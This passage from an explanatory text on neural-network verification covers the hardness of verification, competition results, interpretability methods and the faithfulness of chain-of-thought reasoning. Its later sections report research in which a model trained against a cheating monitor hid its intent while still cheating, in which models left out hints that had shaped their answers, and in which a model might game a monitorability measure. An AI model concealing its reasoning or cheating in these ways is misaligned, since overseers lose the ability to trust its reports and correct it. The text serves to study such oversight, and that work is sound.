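A ReLU network stops after a fixed number of steps, so Rice's theorem does not rule out an exact method for checking it. But deciding whether such a network has a counterexample is NP-complete, as *Reluplex* (2017) showed by turning 3-SAT problems into networks.

The translation can be quite simple. Let each input stand for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the requirement "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", one neuron computes

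ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

which is 1 if all three conditions fail and 0 if at least one holds. Other neurons detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Suppose the network gives a forbidden output exactly when no requirement fails and every input is 0 or 1. Asking whether any input produces that output is then the same as asking whether the formula has a solution. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is already this hard for networks with one layer. Unless P = NP, therefore, no efficient method of inspection can find every hidden behaviour in every network.

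A counterexample is easy to confirm, but a verdict that none exists usually depends on a long calculation by a complicated program, and these calculations are sometimes wrong. In the 2026 competition, one verifier gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and another gave 58. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require verifiers to supply proofs that no counterexample exists, which a simpler program could check.

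### What verifiers can handle

The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers had built it in two months by having Claude write the code. The main part had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

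The broadest guarantees concern small controllers with few inputs. One set of problems combines each controller with a model of the machine it controls. The resulting networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. The task is to prove that a machine starting in any safe starting state never leaves a safe region, as in the water tank example. Another set contains 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. Some of these checks originally took days, but the 2026 competition allowed less than two minutes for each.

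The properties checked in larger networks are much narrower. The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its 18 problems allowed changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make proofs easier. Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained a complete proof for one property of an image classifier with 19 convolutional layers by spreading its parameters over two graphics processors.

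Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. One competition classifier, trained to make proofs easier, correctly labelled 83.5 percent of a standard set of small photographs, and a verifier could prove it robust to pixel changes of up to two steps out of 255 for 66.0 percent of the set. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of eight steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

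A proof about language may cover less than its description suggests. In one set of problems, a network with about 4,000 parameters must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The proof covers a box that contains the numbers for one such question and some rewordings of it. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

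Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round their results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on code that implements networks, including the rounding, and found that the largest networks they could handle had 64 to 512 neurons. For large language models, researchers have turned to statistical claims instead. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, aims to put a rigorous upper bound on the probability of rare unsafe output. Like a test result, such a bound gives little protection against someone who searches for the failing input.

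### Tracing what happens inside

In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers study a network's internal activity and parameters to try to work out how it computes its answers. They look for *features*, patterns of activity that represent something, such as text being inside quotation marks, and for *circuits*, connected parts of the network that together perform a task.

*Circuit Tracing* describes a widely known method in which researchers train a more readable substitute to imitate part of a language model, then graph the steps by which the model, with the substitute in place, reaches a particular answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the original model's computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it reveals may be artefacts of the tools. Tracing a single prompt could also take hours.

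A graph of a substitute model may not describe the original model. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid this problem by dividing the original model's own parameters. They write each grid of parameters as a sum of many very simple grids, called subcomponents. An automatic procedure adjusts the subcomponents so that the model needs only a few of them to process any given text, and switching off any combination of the others leaves its output nearly unchanged.

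They applied this to a language model with 67 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and obtained about 10,000 active subcomponents. On average, the model needed 205 of them to predict the next piece of text. Many had a recognisable function, and editing the relevant ones changed how the model predicted emoticons.

To measure how much of the model's behaviour this explains, they ran it with only the subcomponents the procedure had marked as necessary. This reduced model predicted text as well as the original had after 8 to 12 percent of its training compute. That figure makes the explanation look worse than it is, because most training goes into small improvements. The reduced model gave the correct next piece of text a probability 20 to 27 percent lower than the original did, on a geometric average. When they left in random amounts of the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents, the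 model predicted text as well as the original had after 27 percent of its training compute.

The most important result for a safety guarantee in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* comes from a search for the most damaging combination of "unnecessary" subcomponents to switch off. A standard measure of how far the predictions moved from the original rose from 0.8 after 20 steps of search to 25 after 160, so the parts marked as unnecessary can matter a great deal in the wrong combination. Such combinations may never arise in ordinary use, and the researchers do not think a good explanation has to hold for every one of them. But anyone who wanted to ignore those parts when proving the model safe would need a reason why they could not matter.

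Interpretability is better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If researchers found a circuit that made a model lie in certain situations, they could confirm its role by switching it off and watching the model's behaviour change. Failing to find such a circuit is weak evidence that none exists while much of the model's computation is unexplained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks, and treats mechanistic interpretability as one method among many.

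### Models trained to be readable

Developers can also train a model so that its internal workings are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced almost all of a model's parameters to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks in Python code and, for each task, removed the parts of the model it did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

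One of these circuits determines whether the model closes a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another detects which kind it is. A later part of the model finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text. The circuit has nine connections.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list dilutes this average, so the researchers predicted that the model would then close too few brackets. When they tested this, the model made that mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence that they had understood the mechanism. Reading the circuit also let them find a fault without searching through huge numbers of inputs.

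Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They suggest training a sparse model to imitate a leading model on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception. A researcher needed about a day to explain each of three circuits, although the team had chosen circuits that looked simple.

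Later work has extended the idea. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining parameters can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) changes the whole training process so that users can see how much each concept and each input word contributed to an answer. This helps users judge a particular answer but does not establish how the model will behave on other inputs.

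### Proofs about circuits

If researchers can isolate a small circuit, they may be able to prove facts about it that they cannot prove about the whole network. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this for a circuit that chooses closing quotation marks in a model about the size of GPT-2. The proof covers 1,280 prompts and took 67 seconds. Running the circuit would have been enough to check its choices on those prompts, but the proof also shows that no small disturbance to the circuit's final internal values would change its choice.

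Somani first had to alter the model by removing some operations that are hard to analyse and replacing part of its attention mechanism with a short program. Attempts to find a provable circuit in the original model had failed, and Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". Choosing the right closing bracket is nearly the same task, but the only circuit that did it without error used all 144 of the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text.

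*BlockCert* (2025) studies a larger model, with 1.1 billion parameters. It makes a simplified copy of each block of layers, measures the copy's error on a set of test prompts, and uses a theorem checked in Lean to bound the error of the whole model. The theorem assumes a limit on how much each block can magnify an error from the block before. If each of 20 blocks could double an error, a small error at the start could grow to about a million times its size. Nobody can yet prove a useful limit for every input, so *BlockCert* does not claim a guarantee for all inputs.

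### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Developers can also inspect a model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer. This divides the model's process into readable steps, as Ought wanted, without dividing the model. The steps are a reliable guide only if they are *faithful*, meaning that they reflect what determined the answer.

Researchers cannot directly compare a model's written reasoning with its true reasons, so they change the reasoning or the question and observe how the model responds. One test cuts the reasoning short or inserts a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored what it wrote. Another test adds a misleading influence to the question, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. If the model adopts the suggestion but gives other reasons for its answer, its written reasoning is unfaithful.

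Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) applied these tests to an early Anthropic model in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They compared ordinary reasoning with two ways of dividing a question. For example, to decide whether two bands had the same number of members, the model could first ask how many members each band had. In one method, it wrote and answered such subquestions in a single text. In the other, it answered each subquestion separately, without seeing the original question, and then combined the answers. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

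| Method | Correct answers | Score for sensitivity to shortened reasoning | Score for sensitivity to inserted mistakes | Change in accuracy with a misleading influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6 | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7 | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6 | −3.6 points |

Answering the subquestions separately made the reasoning more faithful on every test but lowered accuracy by about four points. The misleading influence had less effect because the model could not see it while answering most of the subquestions. The question-and-answer format did not give this protection when everything was written in one text, so the benefit came from limiting what the model saw at each step. Drexler relies on the same principle when he restricts what each service receives.

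These tests have limits. A model may keep its answer after someone shortens its reasoning simply because the question was easy. The model in this experiment is also older than the ones trained heavily to reason. Anthropic tested two of these newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Reasoning may be more faithful on problems that a model can't solve without writing down the steps, because the written steps are then part of the computation.

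### How training changes written reasoning

Further training can increase or reduce the faithfulness of a model's reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), researchers at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but often went on cheating.

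Training that rewards only correct answers can have the opposite effect. Researchers had reported that the early stages of such training made reasoning easier to monitor, even though no one was aiming for this. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested the claim on several families of models in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* and found that the effect depends heavily on the training data. Varied data and examples of following instructions were important. Getting better at solving problems did not in itself make a model's reasoning more transparent.

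Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the models' answers becoming less varied and to the models attending more to the question. The answers did not become more dependent on the written reasoning. The text might therefore be more informative to a monitor even though the model could still reach its answer without relying on that reasoning.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes monitorable reasoning an explicit goal of later training. This is sensible, given findings that such reasoning does not reliably appear by itself. But the training has to use some measure of monitorability, and a model might learn to score well on it without revealing more of what determines its answers. Developers would need to keep some tests out of training to detect this.

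### Discovered parts and designed parts

If interpretability keeps improving, developers may not need to divide their systems. A method like that of Braun and colleagues might one day find every mechanism in a trained network. Engineers could then examine those mechanisms as components and keep the performance of a single large model. Progress has been quick. Before 2026, nobody had applied this type of decomposition to a whole language model. The amount of work may not rule this out. If each of 10,000 subcomponents took a day to study, one person would need about 40 years, but a large team of AI agents could finish much sooner, provided people could check the agents' explanations.

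A discovered component still lacks the fixed boundaries of a designed one. A brake controller receives only the signals its designers allow, while a mechanism inside a network may interact with thousands of others, and further training may change it. Gao and colleagues also admit that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, better tools would produce a complete account of the model, but it would be too complicated for anyone to understand.

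Dividing a system does not avoid these problems if its parts are large networks. The self-driving car in the previous section was safe only if its detector reported every stationary obstacle at 60 metres in clear weather. Local robustness cannot establish that the detector does this, because it concerns small changes to particular images.

One set of competition problems suggests a partial solution. A network trained to generate camera images of a vehicle from five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings, passes its images to a second network that estimates the distance. A verifier can then check whether the estimate is close enough to the true distance for every combination of the five numbers within small ranges. The proof applies only to images the generator can produce, so it may not cover a dirty lens or an unusual vehicle.

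*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how engineers can fit such a result into a larger proof. They start from the safety requirement for the whole system and work out what the network must do. A specialised verifier then proves that the network does it, and a proof assistant checks the rest of the proof. The larger proof fails if the verifier can't handle the network.

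Dividing a system can make verification much easier by giving the network a narrow job. Existing verifiers can check a network that advises aircraft based on five numbers, but one that turned camera images directly into steering would be far harder to specify and check. If every part is a large language model, however, as in many of the agent teams developers now run, each part is as opaque as a single undivided model. People can read the messages between the parts, but they can't prove how any part will respond to a message it has never received.
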